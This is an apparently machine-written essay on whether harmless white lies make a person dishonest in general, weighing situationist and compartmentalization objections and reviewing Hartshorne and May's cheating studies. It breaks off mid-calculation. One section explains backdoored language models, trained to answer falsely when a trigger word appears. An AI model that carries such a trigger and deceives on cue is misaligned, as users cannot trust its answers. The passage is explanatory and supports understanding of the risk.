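# Do small lies make a dishonest person? The situationist and compartmentalization objections

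## What the claim says and what the two objections deny

A man thinks the sweater his grandmother knitted for him is hideous, but he tells her that he loves it. Most people call this a white lie and see little wrong in it. Many moralists disagree, mainly because of what the lie does to the man. They hold that telling lies, even occasional harmless ones, makes a person dishonest in general, so the man becomes a little more likely to mislead a customer or cheat on his taxes. This report calls this view the corruption claim.

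Critics have two main objections to the claim. Situationists, who include philosophers and psychologists, think behaviour depends so heavily on the situation that most people have few broad character traits for a small lie to corrupt. The compartmentalization objection draws on machine learning, where researchers often find that a behaviour learned in a narrow setting appears only in that setting. If people learn in a similar way, the man may get into the habit of praising bad presents but stay truthful about everything else.

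In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive someone. Fullinwider notes in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* that this definition has antecedents as far back as Augustine. A lie in this sense is harmless if it does no significant damage to anyone. Some polite falsehoods don't meet the definition. Bok's reviewer in The New York Review of Books recalled the servant who told callers that the lady of the house was "not at home". Callers knew what the phrase meant, so it deceived nobody. The man with the sweater, however, is lying, because he wants his grandmother to believe him.

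Bok herself warns, in a passage from the book that Schulman quotes in *Truth and Consequences*, that people who begin with white lies "can come to resort to more frequent and more serious ...". John Stuart Mill had written in *Utilitarianism* that cultivating a sensitive feeling about truthfulness is one of the most useful things our conduct can do, and weakening that feeling one of the most harmful. Jefferson gave a similar warning earlier, in a letter of 19 August 1785 (*Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Peter Carr*). He wrote that whoever lies once finds it much easier to lie a second and third time, until he lies out of habit, and that falsehood of the tongue leads to falsehood of the heart and in time depraves all the heart's good dispositions.

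All three also had reasons against lying that don't depend on what it does to the liar's character. Mill thought that any departure from the truth weakens people's trust in one another's word, and Jefferson thought that nobody believes a habitual liar even when he tells the truth. Bok's main argument, in Fullinwider's paraphrase, is that lying is unfair, because everyone gains from living among people who mostly tell the truth, and a liar takes that gain while exempting himself from the practice that produces it. Refuting the corruption claim would leave these arguments intact, so it would remove one reason for thinking white lies wrong without showing that they are all right.

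### The claim in three steps

Set out as an argument, the corruption claim runs like this:

1. Telling a harmless lie strengthens some disposition in the liar.
2. That disposition covers other, harmful kinds of dishonesty as well.
3. So occasional harmless lies tend to make the liar dishonest in general.

Jefferson's letter presents the steps in order. Step 1 is his claim that a lie comes easier the second time, and step 2 is his claim that falsehood of the tongue leads to falsehood of the heart. His conclusion is stronger than step 3, because he thought lying would spoil the liar's other good dispositions as well as his honesty. Step 2 is the part of the letter that most needs an argument, but he only asserts it.

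Bok's sentence is harder to classify. The "more frequent" lies might all be about presents. The "more serious" ones might be larger lies of the same kind, as when the man praises his cousin's hopeless novel and the cousin gives up his job to write another. Or they might be lies of a different kind, told to an insurer or a court. Escalation is growth in the size or frequency of lies of the same kind when the liar repeats them. Transfer is an effect of lying in one kind of situation on dishonesty in another kind. Step 1 could produce escalation without step 2, but escalating flattery doesn't make a man generally dishonest unless there is also transfer.

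One of Bok's own examples, which looks like transfer, describes a practice spreading within a profession. Doctors first give sugar pills to unwitting patients as treatment, but Bok wrote, as quoted in The New York Review of Books, that "deception by placebo can spread from therapy and diagnosis to experimentation". A hospital could drift into deceptive experiments because each new doctor takes over the existing custom and stretches it slightly, without any one doctor becoming less honest. The example is a good reason to worry about institutions, but it is weaker support for step 2, which concerns what happens inside a single liar.

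The three steps amount to a prediction about the liar, and this is the causal reading of the corruption claim. (There is also a constitutive reading, on which telling the lie is itself a falling short of honest character, whatever follows.) The prediction compares two histories of the same man. Let D stand for some later, harmful act of dishonesty in a different kind of situation. Then the causal reading comes to this:

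P(D, if he tells his grandmother he loves the sweater) > P(D, if he finds something truthful to say instead)

The claim is that telling small lies helps make a person dishonest, not just that people who tell many white lies also cheat more often. Someone who cared little about the truth would presumably do both, and his white lies would then be a symptom of his character rather than a cause of it. Evidence for the causal claim has to distinguish between these two explanations.

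Steps 1 and 2 also fall a little short of establishing step 3. For the effects to accumulate, the effect of one lie has to last until the next, and the rest of the man's life must not undo it. A person who praises an ugly sweater in December may spend January telling the truth even when it is to his disadvantage. The claim is about occasional lies, but Schulman, explaining Bok, writes of the *habitual* telling of white lies. It is much easier to believe that a daily habit changes someone than that two or three birthday lies a year do.

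### Traits, and what situationists deny

Most of the dispute is about step 2, and so about how broad the strengthened disposition is. A disposition is a property that appears only under certain conditions. A sugar cube is soluble even when dry, because it would dissolve in water. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* uses this example and then applies the idea to people, who have dispositions to act and feel in certain ways. A moral character trait is a fairly stable disposition of this kind for which we can hold the person responsible. A trait that merits praise or gratitude, such as honesty, is a virtue, and one that merits blame or resentment is a vice.

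A trait in this sense makes some behavior more likely but doesn't guarantee it. On the traditional view described in the encyclopedia, a person can act dishonestly once and still have an honest character, and character usually changes slowly and with effort. So people who hold this view shouldn't think that a single white lie makes an honest person dishonest. They can still think that each lie changes a person's character slightly and that these changes add up, which is all that step 3 requires.

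The traditional view also takes traits to be robust, which matters more for the argument. An honest person tends to tell the truth to friends, family, colleagues and students alike. Someone who is truthful with her friends but consistently lies to her parents and teachers does not have the virtue of honesty. A disposition that appears reliably across many kinds of situation is called a global trait. Anyone who thinks character is a set of global traits will find step 2 natural, even obvious. If the same disposition shapes what the man says to his grandmother and what he writes on his tax return, then whatever weakens it in one case weakens it in the other.

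Situationists, the best-known philosophers among them being Gilbert Harman and John Doris, deny that most people have dispositions this broad. They can accept step 1. Perhaps the man does become more willing to praise presents, or to tell his grandmother what she wants to hear. But if no single disposition governs how he treats both his grandmother and the tax office, lying to her cannot weaken one. The objection also challenges the wording of step 3, because if situationists are right, few people are ever "dishonest in general". It leaves open whether a lie could affect conduct elsewhere in some other way, for instance by changing what the liar thinks he can get away with.

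Schulman's story about her eight-year-old daughter, Sophie, shows the appeal of both pictures of character. Sophie could not bring herself to praise a schoolmate's new bicycle. She was willing to wear a purple sweater to please her grandmother, but not to say falsely that she would like it. Schulman calls truthfulness an organizing trait for Sophie, and it sounds like a global one. Then a classmate asked, as a taunt, who still liked Barney, the purple dinosaur from children's television, and Sophie could not admit in public that she did. A few days later she told one friend at the kitchen table. As far as anyone can tell, her scruples were the same on both occasions, and the audience made the difference. One child's story cannot settle anything, but it illustrates how a person may have a real and fairly broad concern for honesty and still behave very differently from one setting to the next.

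### Language models, and what stays in its compartment

The compartmentalization objection uses some terms from machine learning. A language model is a program that takes in a piece of text, called the prompt, and continues it a small fragment at a time. Its output depends on a very large set of numbers inside it. Developers set those numbers by training, which means running the model on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting the numbers so that it predicts the next fragment better. Finetuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually to give the model a particular skill or manner. For example, a developer could finetune a model to flatter people about their presents by using a few thousand examples of such flattery.

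Finetuning can also tie a behaviour to a cue in the prompt. Suppose the training examples contain truthful answers to ordinary questions and false answers to questions that include a certain odd word. The model may then answer truthfully unless a question includes that word. Engineers call the cue a trigger and say the model has a backdoor. Researchers have built such models on purpose, and in some of them the trained behaviour rarely appears without the trigger. Containment, or compartmentalization, means that a trained behaviour appears only when its cue is present.

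In people, a present might work as a cue in the same way. The man has learned to say something warm when someone hands him a gift and waits for his reaction, and that lesson has nothing to do with invoices. Like the situationist objection, this one denies step 2 but not step 1, but it requires much less. Situationists have to defend a general thesis about how human behaviour is organized, whereas the compartmentalization objection can allow that people have global traits, including honesty, and add only that this particular habit is confined to presents. A man could be thoroughly honest apart from that small, stable exception.

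One piece of behaviour can fit many dispositions, which is a difficulty for both sides. When the man praises the sweater, he may be strengthening a disposition to praise presents, to spare his grandmother's feelings, to say whatever will get him past an awkward moment, or to treat the truth as optional when it suits him. The first would do no harm elsewhere, but the last would also affect what he puts on his tax return. Defenders of the corruption claim tend to assume that the lie strengthens one of the broad dispositions, and their opponents that it strengthens a narrow one. The lie itself isn't evidence for either assumption, because his words are the same in every case. One has to look at what he does in other situations.

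The same question arises for a model finetuned on flattery about presents. The machine version of the corruption claim is that training a model to tell harmless lies makes it dishonest in general. A model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so telling one user a white lie does not change what the model will tell the next. The machine version is therefore about lies in the training examples, whereas the human claim is about lies that a person tells of his own accord and supposedly learns from.

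Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out its positions on white lies and, separately, on narrow training in *Claude's Constitution*. The document describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for Claude, and the company uses it in training. The section on honesty considers telling someone that you love a gift you dislike. Anthropic acknowledges that many people think such lies are acceptable, but says Claude "should not even tell white lies of this kind". Lying is not among the document's absolute prohibitions, though Anthropic wants the honesty requirement to function in a way quite similar to one. Role-play and persuasive essays written at a user's request do not count as lies, since both parties know that the words are not sincere assertions.

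The passage on training comes earlier, where Anthropic explains why it generally prefers cultivating good judgment in Claude to imposing unexplained rules. Its "present understanding" is that training Claude in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is. For example, Anthropic considers a rule of always recommending professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. If Claude learned to follow this rule even in unusual cases where it did not help the person, Anthropic thinks Claude might come to see itself as the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the needs of the person it is talking to.

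Anthropic's reasons for strict honesty are that honesty is a core part of human ethics, that people must be able to trust what increasingly capable and influential AI systems tell them, and that Claude talks with so many people that a lie which seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in it generally. It adds that honesty includes refusing to deceive oneself. It does not combine the two passages to argue that developers should not train a model to tell white lies because training on a narrow behaviour has broad effects. The reasons about trust are close to Mill's worry about human assertion, and they would hold even if a model's white lies had no effect on the rest of its conduct.

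The training passage is still a version of step 2, with "often" where Jefferson allowed no exceptions. The mechanism is also different. Jefferson had in mind a habit that grows stronger with use, and Mill had in mind a feeling that grows weaker, whereas Anthropic describes a change in the model's picture of itself. That picture could in principle be broad after very little training, if the examples seemed to show what sort of character produced them.

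In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026), who helped write Claude's constitution but was speaking only for himself, said that AI constitutions matter more for creating and grading training data than as instructions to the model. If he is right, a constitution that permitted white lies could well lead to training data that contains white lies or gives them good grades. The developer would then need to know whether the model had learned something only about presents or something broader about telling the truth.

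## Two readings: a lie as part of bad character, and a lie as its cause

According to the corruption claim, small lies make a person dishonest, but "make" can be read in two ways. On the causal reading, the lie about the sweater raises the chance that the man will be dishonest later, much as smoking makes people ill by damaging their lungs over many years. On the constitutive reading, the lie makes him dishonest in the way that marrying makes a man a husband, which happens at once because a husband is a married man. An honest man would not have said that he loved the sweater, so this man fell short of honesty in saying it, even if he never lies again.

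The causal reading would be seriously weakened if people who took up white lies were no more likely, ten years later, to cheat a customer than similar people who had avoided them. That finding would not affect the constitutive reading, which is a claim about what honesty is. Its critics have to dispute that claim, and they might do so by describing someone who tells a few white lies and asking whether we would, on reflection, refuse to call her honest.

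### Kant and Miller on what honesty requires

Immanuel Kant gave the purest version of the constitutive reading in his *Doctrine of Virtue*. He had earlier discussed lying as a wrong done to other people, but he now treated it as above all a violation of a duty the liar owes to himself, as Bacin (2013) explains in *The Perfect Duty to Oneself Merely as a Moral Being*. Any harm to the hearer is a separate offence, against the duty of benevolence. We can therefore blame someone for a lie that hurts nobody, or even for one that happens to help the hearer.

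Kant's reason concerns maxims, the principles people act on. On Bacin's interpretation, the liar acts on a principle that he cannot declare even to his own conscience, and he pretends to be someone who acts on a better one. This makes him contemptible in his own eyes, even if no one finds him out. The argument seems to fit a swindler much better than the man with the sweater, who can tell his wife in the car exactly what he did and why, and feel no shame about it. A Kantian could reply that the man is deceiving himself, but that would need a further argument.

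One can also agree with Kant that lying is a matter of the liar's dignity and still excuse the lie about the sweater. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, compares Kant's view with the code of honour. Men of honour thought that a lie could degrade the liar only if he told it for selfish ends, especially out of fear. The code even seemed to require a lie in some circumstances.

The contemporary philosopher Christian Miller has a more detailed account of honesty. Its central idea, according to the abstract of his 2021 book *Honesty* in the Honesty Project's *Research Publications*, is that an honest person "reliably does not intentionally distort the facts" as she sees them. Honesty therefore depends on what a person believes, even if the belief is false. In an interview with Miller's Book Review (2026), a newsletter that he doesn't write, Miller said that people who sincerely called the Earth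 flat thousands of years ago were honest but mistaken. Someone who called it round to fool a neighbour would have been dishonest, even though the statement was true.

Miller uses "distort" to cover cheating, stealing and misleading people with true statements, as well as lying. A husband misleads his wife this way when he tells her that he was at the bar with the guys and leaves out where he went afterwards. The man with the sweater would still be distorting the facts, though not lying, if he told his grandmother that he had never seen anything like it and hoped she would take this as praise.

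Honest behaviour isn't enough for the virtue of honesty either. In *Motivation and the Virtue of Honesty*, Miller (2020) argues that the honest person must also have good motives, such as caring or fairness, not purely self-interested ones. A man who never lies, but only because he is afraid of getting caught, does not have the virtue.

Miller distinguishes between whether an act is honest and whether it is right. In Orbiter's *The Neglected Virtue*, he says that if Nazis come to the door looking for the Jewish family you are hiding, the honest thing is to tell them the truth. But he thinks compassion outweighs honesty here and that you are morally required to lie. He told Miller's Book Review that he doesn't excuse most white lies, though he would excuse one told to someone whose mental health was so fragile that a negative comment could cause a breakdown.

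His reasons are mostly practical. If a husband tells his wife that he loves an outfit he hates, she will probably buy it, he will have to keep up the pretence whenever she wears it, and if she finds out, she may wonder what else he has lied about. None of these reasons involves damage to the husband's character. Having to keep up the pretence does give him a reason to tell more lies about the outfit, but that reason comes from the situation he has created, and a person of sound character could face it too.

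### Three white lies a year

How many lies does "reliably" allow? Suppose Ruth tells three white lies a year, all about presents, and otherwise never lies, cheats or misleads people.

If Ruth makes fifty sincere statements a day, she makes 18,250 a year, and more than 99.9% of them are truthful, which makes her sound very reliable. But if she gets exactly three disappointing presents a year, she lies about every one of them. Both descriptions are accurate, and they differ only in what we count as an opportunity to lie.

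Miller says "reliably" includes both stability over time and consistency across situations. Ruth's conduct is very stable but not quite consistent, because in one small kind of situation nobody should rely on her word. Another person might tell three lies a year in no pattern, and there would be no subject on which her word was worthless. Ruth tells no more lies than this person but is less consistent. So we can't tell whether someone meets Miller's definition by counting their lies.

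Philosophers also disagree about how much of a virtue a person must have in order to have it at all. Some of the Stoics thought that a person is either perfectly virtuous or not virtuous, and on that view Ruth is not honest. Someone can fail this standard without telling any lies. Rosalind Hursthouse, whom Miller quotes, imagines seeing a stranger drop a full purse and having to fight the temptation to keep it. She says that a person who resists and returns the purse is still "less than thoroughly honest".

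On the strict view, a liar lacks the virtue of honesty, but it is hard to say that his lie took it away. Ruth presumably told her first lie as a small child. If one lie is enough to rule out honesty, she lost hers then or never had it, and this year's three lies made no difference. The same is true of nearly everyone a moralist might warn against white lies.

Christine Swanton sets a lower standard in *Virtue Ethics: A Pluralistic View* (2003), where she takes a virtue to be a disposition to respond to the things it concerns in an excellent or good enough way. Daniel Russell similarly argues in *Practical Intelligence and the Virtues* (2009) that someone who is virtuous enough simply is virtuous, even though she could be more so. Miller also thinks that virtue comes in degrees above some cut-off, and that Abraham Lincoln could have told a few lies and still been an honest man.

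It is hard to say where the cut-off for honesty lies, but Miller's account of compassion suggests what one might look like. Westra's *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* quotes one of Miller's minimum conditions for that virtue, that a compassionate person will typically try to help when the need is obvious and the effort very small. A matching condition for honesty might be that an honest person typically tells the truth when someone needs it and telling it requires little sacrifice. Ruth easily meets this condition, because her grandmother doesn't need an accurate opinion of the sweater, and Ruth tells people the truth when they do need it.

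Robert Adams offers a third possibility in *A Theory of Virtue* (2006), arguing that virtues can be real even if they are frail and fragmentary. A frail virtue gives way under enough pressure, and a fragmentary one covers only some parts of life. On this view, Ruth's honesty is genuine but has a small piece missing. This is probably the most natural description of her, and if it is correct, the constitutive reading is right that she would be a little more honest if she stopped lying about presents.

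It doesn't follow that the gap in Ruth's honesty will grow. She could tell her three lies a year for fifty years, and the gap would be as small at the end as at the beginning. Anyone who expects it to grow is relying on the causal reading and needs evidence for that reading.

Even if Ruth did lack the virtue of honesty, she wouldn't have to be dishonest. Miller told the newsletter that the two categories "are not exhaustive", because honesty requires good motives and good behaviour, and dishonesty requires bad motives and bad behaviour. A person with good motives and bad behaviour, or the reverse, is somewhere in between. His example was someone who behaves honestly for selfish reasons, but the same reasoning should apply to someone who lies out of kindness. Three white lies are also very little evidence for calling someone dishonest, since Miller writes in another abstract in the Honesty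 Project list that dishonesty has at least five dimensions, and that we should assess a person on all of them before making an overall judgment.

### A lie as evidence, and a lie as a broken policy

People easily confuse these readings with two others. On the evidential reading, a white lie shows other people what the liar's character was already like. It neither damages his character nor amounts to a flaw in it. Someone who hears the man praise the sweater might think, "So that's how easily he lies," and trust him less about other things. If this reading is right, there would be no point in persuading him to stop telling white lies for the sake of his character, because stopping would only remove the evidence.

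How wrong an act is differs from how much it reveals about the person who does it. Westra describes a study by Uhlmann, Zhu and Diermeier in which people thought hitting a coworker in anger was less permissible than calling a coworker a racial slur under one's breath, but took the slur as much stronger evidence of bad character. So a harmless lie could in principle still reveal a lot about the liar.

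We probably can't learn much about a person's honesty from a white lie, because so many people tell them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 people are dishonest, and that 18 of those 20 would praise an ugly sweater, as would 64 of the other 80. Of the 82 people who praise it, 18 are dishonest, so hearing the lie should raise our estimate that the speaker is dishonest only from 20% to 22%. Of the 18 who don't praise it, 2 are dishonest, so a refusal should lower our estimate to 11%. With these numbers, we learn more from a refusal to tell a white lie than from the lie itself.

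People may well draw stronger conclusions than this. Psychologists use the term "fundamental attribution error" for the tendency to explain what someone does by their character even when the situation explains it better. According to Westra's summary, Miller thinks this tendency leads us to attribute virtues and vices to people after seeing a single act. The situationist objection also applies in full to the evidential reading. If no broad trait governs both what the man says about presents and what he writes on his tax return, his praise of the sweater can't be evidence of one.

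On the policy reading, a lie matters if it breaks a rule the liar has set for herself. Suppose a woman has decided never to lie. She may accept that a particular lie would do no harm and still think she shouldn't tell it, because she doesn't trust herself to recognize the harmless ones, or because she wants other people to be able to take her word without checking. The title of a paper by Jensen, Levine, White and Huppert in the Honesty Project list expresses this attitude. It begins "Lying is ethical, but honesty is the best policy" and goes on to attribute people's moral preference for unconditional honesty to their desire to avoid harmful lies.

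A policy of honesty can include exceptions. MacIntyre (1994) quotes Samuel Johnson, who thought that, as a general rule, truth should never be violated, because "full security by mutual faith" makes life much more comfortable. Johnson immediately added that there must be some exceptions, such as when a murderer asks you which way a man has gone. John Henry Newman, summarizing the tradition to which Johnson belonged, said that its members all took a just reason for lying to be "extreme, rare, great, or at least special".

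An ugly sweater is none of these, so Ruth would be breaking Johnson's rule, but she may never have adopted it. If her own policy is to tell the truth except about presents, the lie doesn't break it. Two people can therefore tell the same white lie while only one of them breaks a commitment. Whether breaking a personal rule once makes it harder to keep afterwards is a separate, causal question.

### Logical and psychological slopes

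Warnings about white lies often take the form of a slippery slope argument, and philosophers distinguish two main kinds. A logical slope concerns justification. Once you allow the first case, you have no principled way to refuse the next one, because the reason you gave for the first applies just as well to the second. A psychological slope concerns what people actually do. Allowing the first case makes them more likely to go on to the next, whether or not it is justified. (There are also cultural slopes, on which one person's conduct changes what a group regards as normal. Bok's worry about placebos spreading from treatment to experiments is probably best understood this way.)

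The causal reading describes a psychological slope. A man can slide down it even though he knows that each lie is harder to defend than the last. The policy reading involves a logical slope, because policies contain general terms and someone has to decide what those terms cover. If Ruth makes an exception for presents, she has to decide whether a home-cooked dinner counts as a present, and then whether a poem does. The evidential reading involves no slope, because the lie doesn't change the liar. The constitutive reading doesn't need one, because he has already fallen short by telling the lie.

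The lack of a sharp line between honesty and dishonesty doesn't show that there is no difference between them, though a threshold view of virtue can seem to create a logical slope of its own. If three white lies a year are compatible with honesty, it would be odd to say that four aren't, and the same goes for five, and eventually for five hundred. But we can tell a bald man from a man with a full head of hair, even though no single hair makes the difference.

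A person can be on one kind of slope without being on the other. A man might have an excellent argument for lying only about presents and still drift into telling other lies. Ruth might have no argument for treating presents differently from poems, yet never lie about a poem because it doesn't occur to her.

### Why the constitutive reading survives, and what this costs

Neither main objection counts against the constitutive reading. Situationists say that few people have broad traits such as honesty, and a defender of the strict view can agree, since he thinks one lie shows that a person lacks the virtue. Miller concludes from psychological experiments that most people have mixed traits, which are neither virtues nor vices. The compartmentalization objection says that the habit of praising presents may stay confined to presents. Even if it does, the man would still have fallen short of honesty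 by lying in December.

This evidence does not count against the reading, because the reading involves no prediction about what the liar will do next. Calling someone honest in Miller's sense does involve prediction, since "reliably" covers her future behaviour in many situations. But calling this lie a lapse from honesty only describes what has already happened, so no later discovery about the man's tax returns could show that the description was wrong.

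For the same reason, the constitutive reading cannot by itself show that someone who tells occasional lies is generally dishonest. A man who drinks one glass of sherry every Christmas is by definition not a teetotaller, but that doesn't suggest he gets drunk at other times of the year. Similarly, we can define "honest" so strictly that anyone who tells a white lie is "not honest". But most people who hear that small lies make a man dishonest in general will take it as a warning that he is likely to deceive them about something that matters, which the definition gives them no reason to expect.

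The same is true of a language model. One that falsely praises users' presents is not perfectly honest, and a developer can know this without running any tests. But she still wouldn't know whether the model will tell the truth about a drug's side effects.

### The reply from principle

The best reply is that a person who accepts harmless lies already holds a general principle that permits them. Perhaps when Ruth praises a present, she is relying on something like this:

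It is all right to deceive someone when I judge that it will do no harm.

The principle covers more than presents. It applies to poems and dinners, and to Ruth's taxes if she judges that the government won't miss forty dollars. On this view, the defender of the corruption claim doesn't have to show that a habit spreads from one part of her life to another, because the principle was general from the start. Kant's focus on maxims fits this view. If we judge the principle and not the single act, it matters a great deal that one small act can rest on a very broad principle.

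The reply has some force because reasons generalize. If Ruth's whole defence of the lie about the sweater is that the truth would hurt and the lie won't, then to be consistent she must reach the same verdict wherever both are true. She can't say that presents are special unless she can explain why.

Ruth might think, though, that people who give presents are asking for thanks more than for information, and that it is all right to say something false when nobody will act on it and the speaker has nothing to gain. That principle is also general, but it wouldn't permit her to lie on her taxes. The defender of the corruption claim now has the same problem that Kant's interpreters have long struggled with, which is how specifically to state the maxim behind an act. One lie fits many principles, just as it fits many dispositions, and Ruth may have blurted hers out without holding any of them.

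Even the broad principle permits only harmless deception, so it doesn't allow Ruth to defraud an insurer. If she applied it correctly, she would never do anyone significant damage. But she may misapply it, because she decides what counts as harmless and sometimes has a stake in the answer. Miller (2020) quotes a suggestion by Nina Mazar and her colleagues that people can cheat within a certain range without thinking any worse of themselves. If that is right, the forty dollars could easily come to seem harmless. But this is a psychological claim about how people judge their own conduct, and we can't establish it by examining the concept of honesty.

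The reply also changes the claim it was meant to defend. If Ruth's trouble is the principle she holds, her lies don't make her dishonest. She would hold the same principle in a year when she liked all her presents and had no occasion to lie, and giving up white lies wouldn't help her unless she also gave up the principle. The reply instead supports a version of the evidential reading, on which the white lie is a sign of a permissive attitude she already had.

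That version predicts that people who approve of harmless lies will be laxer than others in quite different settings, such as when they fill in an expense claim or mark their own test. Situationists would expect the setting to matter much more than the principle.

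## How far honest behaviour in one situation predicts it in another

Psychologists have been testing whether honesty in one situation predicts honesty in another for about a century. The basic method is to give the same people chances to deceive in several settings and see whether those who take the first chance also take the others. Hartshorne and May did this with American schoolchildren on a very large scale in *Studies in deceit* (1928), and found that the children behaved much less consistently across settings than most teachers of the time expected.

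By the end of the 1920s most American school systems required some form of character education, as Fairchild (2006) recounts in a thesis on the study and its influence, and the usual assumption was that a child who learned to be honest in the classroom would be honest elsewhere. At a conference in Chicago in February 1928, the educator William Kilpatrick said that schools should build honesty into children so that, when the time came, "the appropriate conduct will carry itself". May told the same conference that "Habits are specific, and they transfer only to situations that have elements in common." If May was right, that counts against Kilpatrick's belief that small honest acts would make a child honest in general, and also against step 2 of the corruption claim, where the moralist holds that small lies will make a person dishonest in general.

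### The children and the tests

For their work on deceit, Hartshorne and May tested 10,865 pupils for an average of four hours each. They wanted children from grades three to twelve (roughly ages eight to eighteen), though most of the groups they described fell between grades four and eight. The children came from 23 populations, including an orphanage, several private schools, some rural districts, a crowded city neighbourhood of recent Russian Jewish immigrants, and a suburb where the very rich and the very poor sent their children to the same public schools.

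Children who cheat may not admit it, so the researchers needed tests that would detect cheating directly. In their most dependable classroom method, pupils took a test, such as a 120-item vocabulary test, and handed in their papers. The researchers made an exact copy of every paper. At a later class session, they returned the originals unmarked, gave out an answer key, and asked the pupils to score their own work. No teacher was in the room, and the proctor did not supervise. The researchers then compared the papers with the copies to find any answers that pupils had changed to raise their scores.

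Another method detected cheating from results that were very unlikely without it. A child had to solve a puzzle with his eyes shut. For one wooden-block puzzle, the researchers put the chance of succeeding three times in a row without looking at 1 in 4,096. Even if all 10,865 pupils had tried that puzzle honestly, only two or three would have succeeded by luck, so a child who succeeded had almost certainly peeped.

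They also tried to catch pupils copying from a neighbour by handing out two versions of a test that looked the same but had different answers. They gave the method up after trials with some sixth graders and two large university classes because the results were too hard to interpret. Even with a seating plan, they often couldn't tell whether anyone had copied.

Outside the classroom, pupils could get improper help with work done at home, misreport their results in athletic contests, or cheat at party games. To test for stealing, the researchers gave children a chance to take money or small objects. To test for lying, they asked pupils whether they had cheated on the earlier tests. They also asked about approved and disapproved conduct, where a child could answer falsely to make a good impression.

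The researchers drew up ten requirements for a good test and conceded that no technique met them all. One requirement was that the examiner should guard against being deceptive himself, which is hard to reconcile with copying children's papers to detect dishonesty.

Two features of the tests matter for the corruption claim. First, children cheated or lied in them for a better score, money or reputation, never to spare someone else's feelings, as in the lie about the sweater. The results therefore measure how far one kind of selfish deceit goes with another, and applying them to white lies requires a further assumption. Second, one of the lying tests could catch only children who had already cheated, because the others had nothing to hide, so some agreement between cheating and that kind of lying was guaranteed.

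### What a correlation of 0.2 means

The correlation between any two of the situations in which Hartshorne and May tested children's honesty was only around 0.20, according to *Moral Character* (2025), a chapter in a handbook edited by Bertram Malle and Philip Robbins. A correlation of 1 would mean that a child's score on one test fixed his score on the other, while 0 would mean that one score was no help in predicting the other, at least with a straight line.

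Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 children take two tests and that half of them cheat on each. A correlation of 0.2 would then look like this:

| | Cheat on the second test | Don't cheat on the second test |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat on the first test | 30 | 20 |
| Don't cheat on the first test | 20 | 30 |

If the tests had nothing in common, there would be 25 children in each cell. If we learn that a child cheated on the first test, we should raise our estimate of the chance that he will cheat on the second from 50% to 60%. If we then predicted that he would cheat, we would still be wrong about four times in ten. A teacher who catches a boy changing his vocabulary answers has learned only a little about how he will behave at a party.

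The same is true if we measure how much each child cheats. If the scores follow a bell curve and a girl cheats more than 84% of her classmates do on one test, our best guess is that she will cheat more than about 58% of them do on another.

Crude tests are unlikely to explain the weak correlations between different situations, because a test that measures badly will correlate poorly even with a repetition of itself. When Hartshorne and May compared children's behaviour on similar tests, such as two that the children marked with an answer key, they found correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. A child who altered his answers on one such test usually did so on the other.

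We can use those figures to estimate how much of the problem is due to crude measurement. The standard correction divides the correlation between two tests by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where a test's reliability is its correlation with a repetition of itself. If both reliabilities are 0.75, the corrected figure is

0.20 / √(0.75 × 0.75) ≈ 0.27

This is higher, but still low. Most of the inconsistency seems to lie in the children's behaviour and not in the measurements.

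The two psychologists concluded that honesty is a collection of specific habits. They wrote that it is not an "inner entity" but "a function of the situation" (quoted in John Doris, *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of *Lack of Character*, 2002). Describing honesty as specific habits fits their results better than calling it a function of the situation. When the children faced the same answer key, some cheated and others didn't, and they mostly did the same thing the next time. If behaviour depended on the situation alone, they would all have acted alike. But the children lacked a habit that carried over from the answer key to the party game.

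Both men came to the data with a theory. They worked under the direction of Edward Thorndike, a psychologist at Columbia who had long studied behaviour as a set of specific responses to specific circumstances. Before presenting any results in *Studies in deceit*, they suggested that moral education fails because there may be no general trait of honesty for it to bring out. This doesn't make the correlations wrong, but it is a reason to look at how others have interpreted them.

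### Reanalysing the children's scores

Correlations can follow a pattern even when their average is low. J. B. Maller, who had worked on the inquiry as a student, looked for one in *General and Specific Factors in Character* (1934). He took correlations between measures of several aspects of character and applied a test that the psychologist Charles Spearman had invented to study intelligence.

The idea behind Spearman's test is simple. Suppose that a single general factor is the only thing that four tests have in common, and that they correlate with that factor at 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their correlations with the factor, so tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.30, tests 3 and 4 at 0.12, tests 1 and 3 at 0.24, and tests 2 and 4 at 0.15. Now multiply the correlations in pairs:

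0.30 × 0.12 = 0.036, and 0.24 × 0.15 = 0.036

The products are equal, as they will be for any four tests that share only one factor, however weakly. If the products in real data differ by more than chance would allow, one factor isn't enough to explain the correlations.

Maller concluded that the character tests shared a general factor, but he took it to be a readiness to give up an immediate gain for a larger one later, which is closer to patience than to love of truth. His interpretation may be wrong, but a common factor could have several explanations. Children who cheat on several tests might share a weak regard for the truth. They might also be impatient, anxious about their marks, or so far behind in their schoolwork that they have a reason to cheat on every test, and telling white lies would not have put them behind.

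Almost thirty years later, Roger Burton reanalysed the same children's scores in *Generality of honesty reconsidered* (1963). He found evidence of a modest general tendency towards honesty, though he agreed with the original researchers that children do not divide into the honest and the dishonest. This seems the right way to read a correlation of 0.2. Situationists and believers in character each have a point, since the correlation is far below 1 but, in a sample of thousands, certainly not 0.

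### What happens when we add up many acts

Seymour Epstein and Edward O'Brien offered a different defence of broad traits in 1985, after re-examining several of the classic studies, including this one. They argued that critics had been comparing single acts, which are a poor measure of anyone. Single answers on an intelligence test also correlate weakly with each other, but nobody concludes that the test measures nothing. To find out whether children differ in honesty, we should add up what each child does on many occasions and compare the totals.

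The Spearman-Brown formula gives the gain from doing this. Suppose we have a large stock of tests, any two of which correlate at r. If we give children k of them, and later k others, the correlation between the two totals is

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula can be derived by scaling every test to a variance of 1. The total of k tests then has a variance of k, one for each test, plus k(k − 1)r, because each test correlates at r with the k − 1 others. Each test in the first set also correlates at r with each of the k tests in the second, so the covariance between the two totals is k²r. Dividing k²r by k + k(k − 1)r and cancelling a k gives the formula.

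With r = 0.20 and ten tests, the result is

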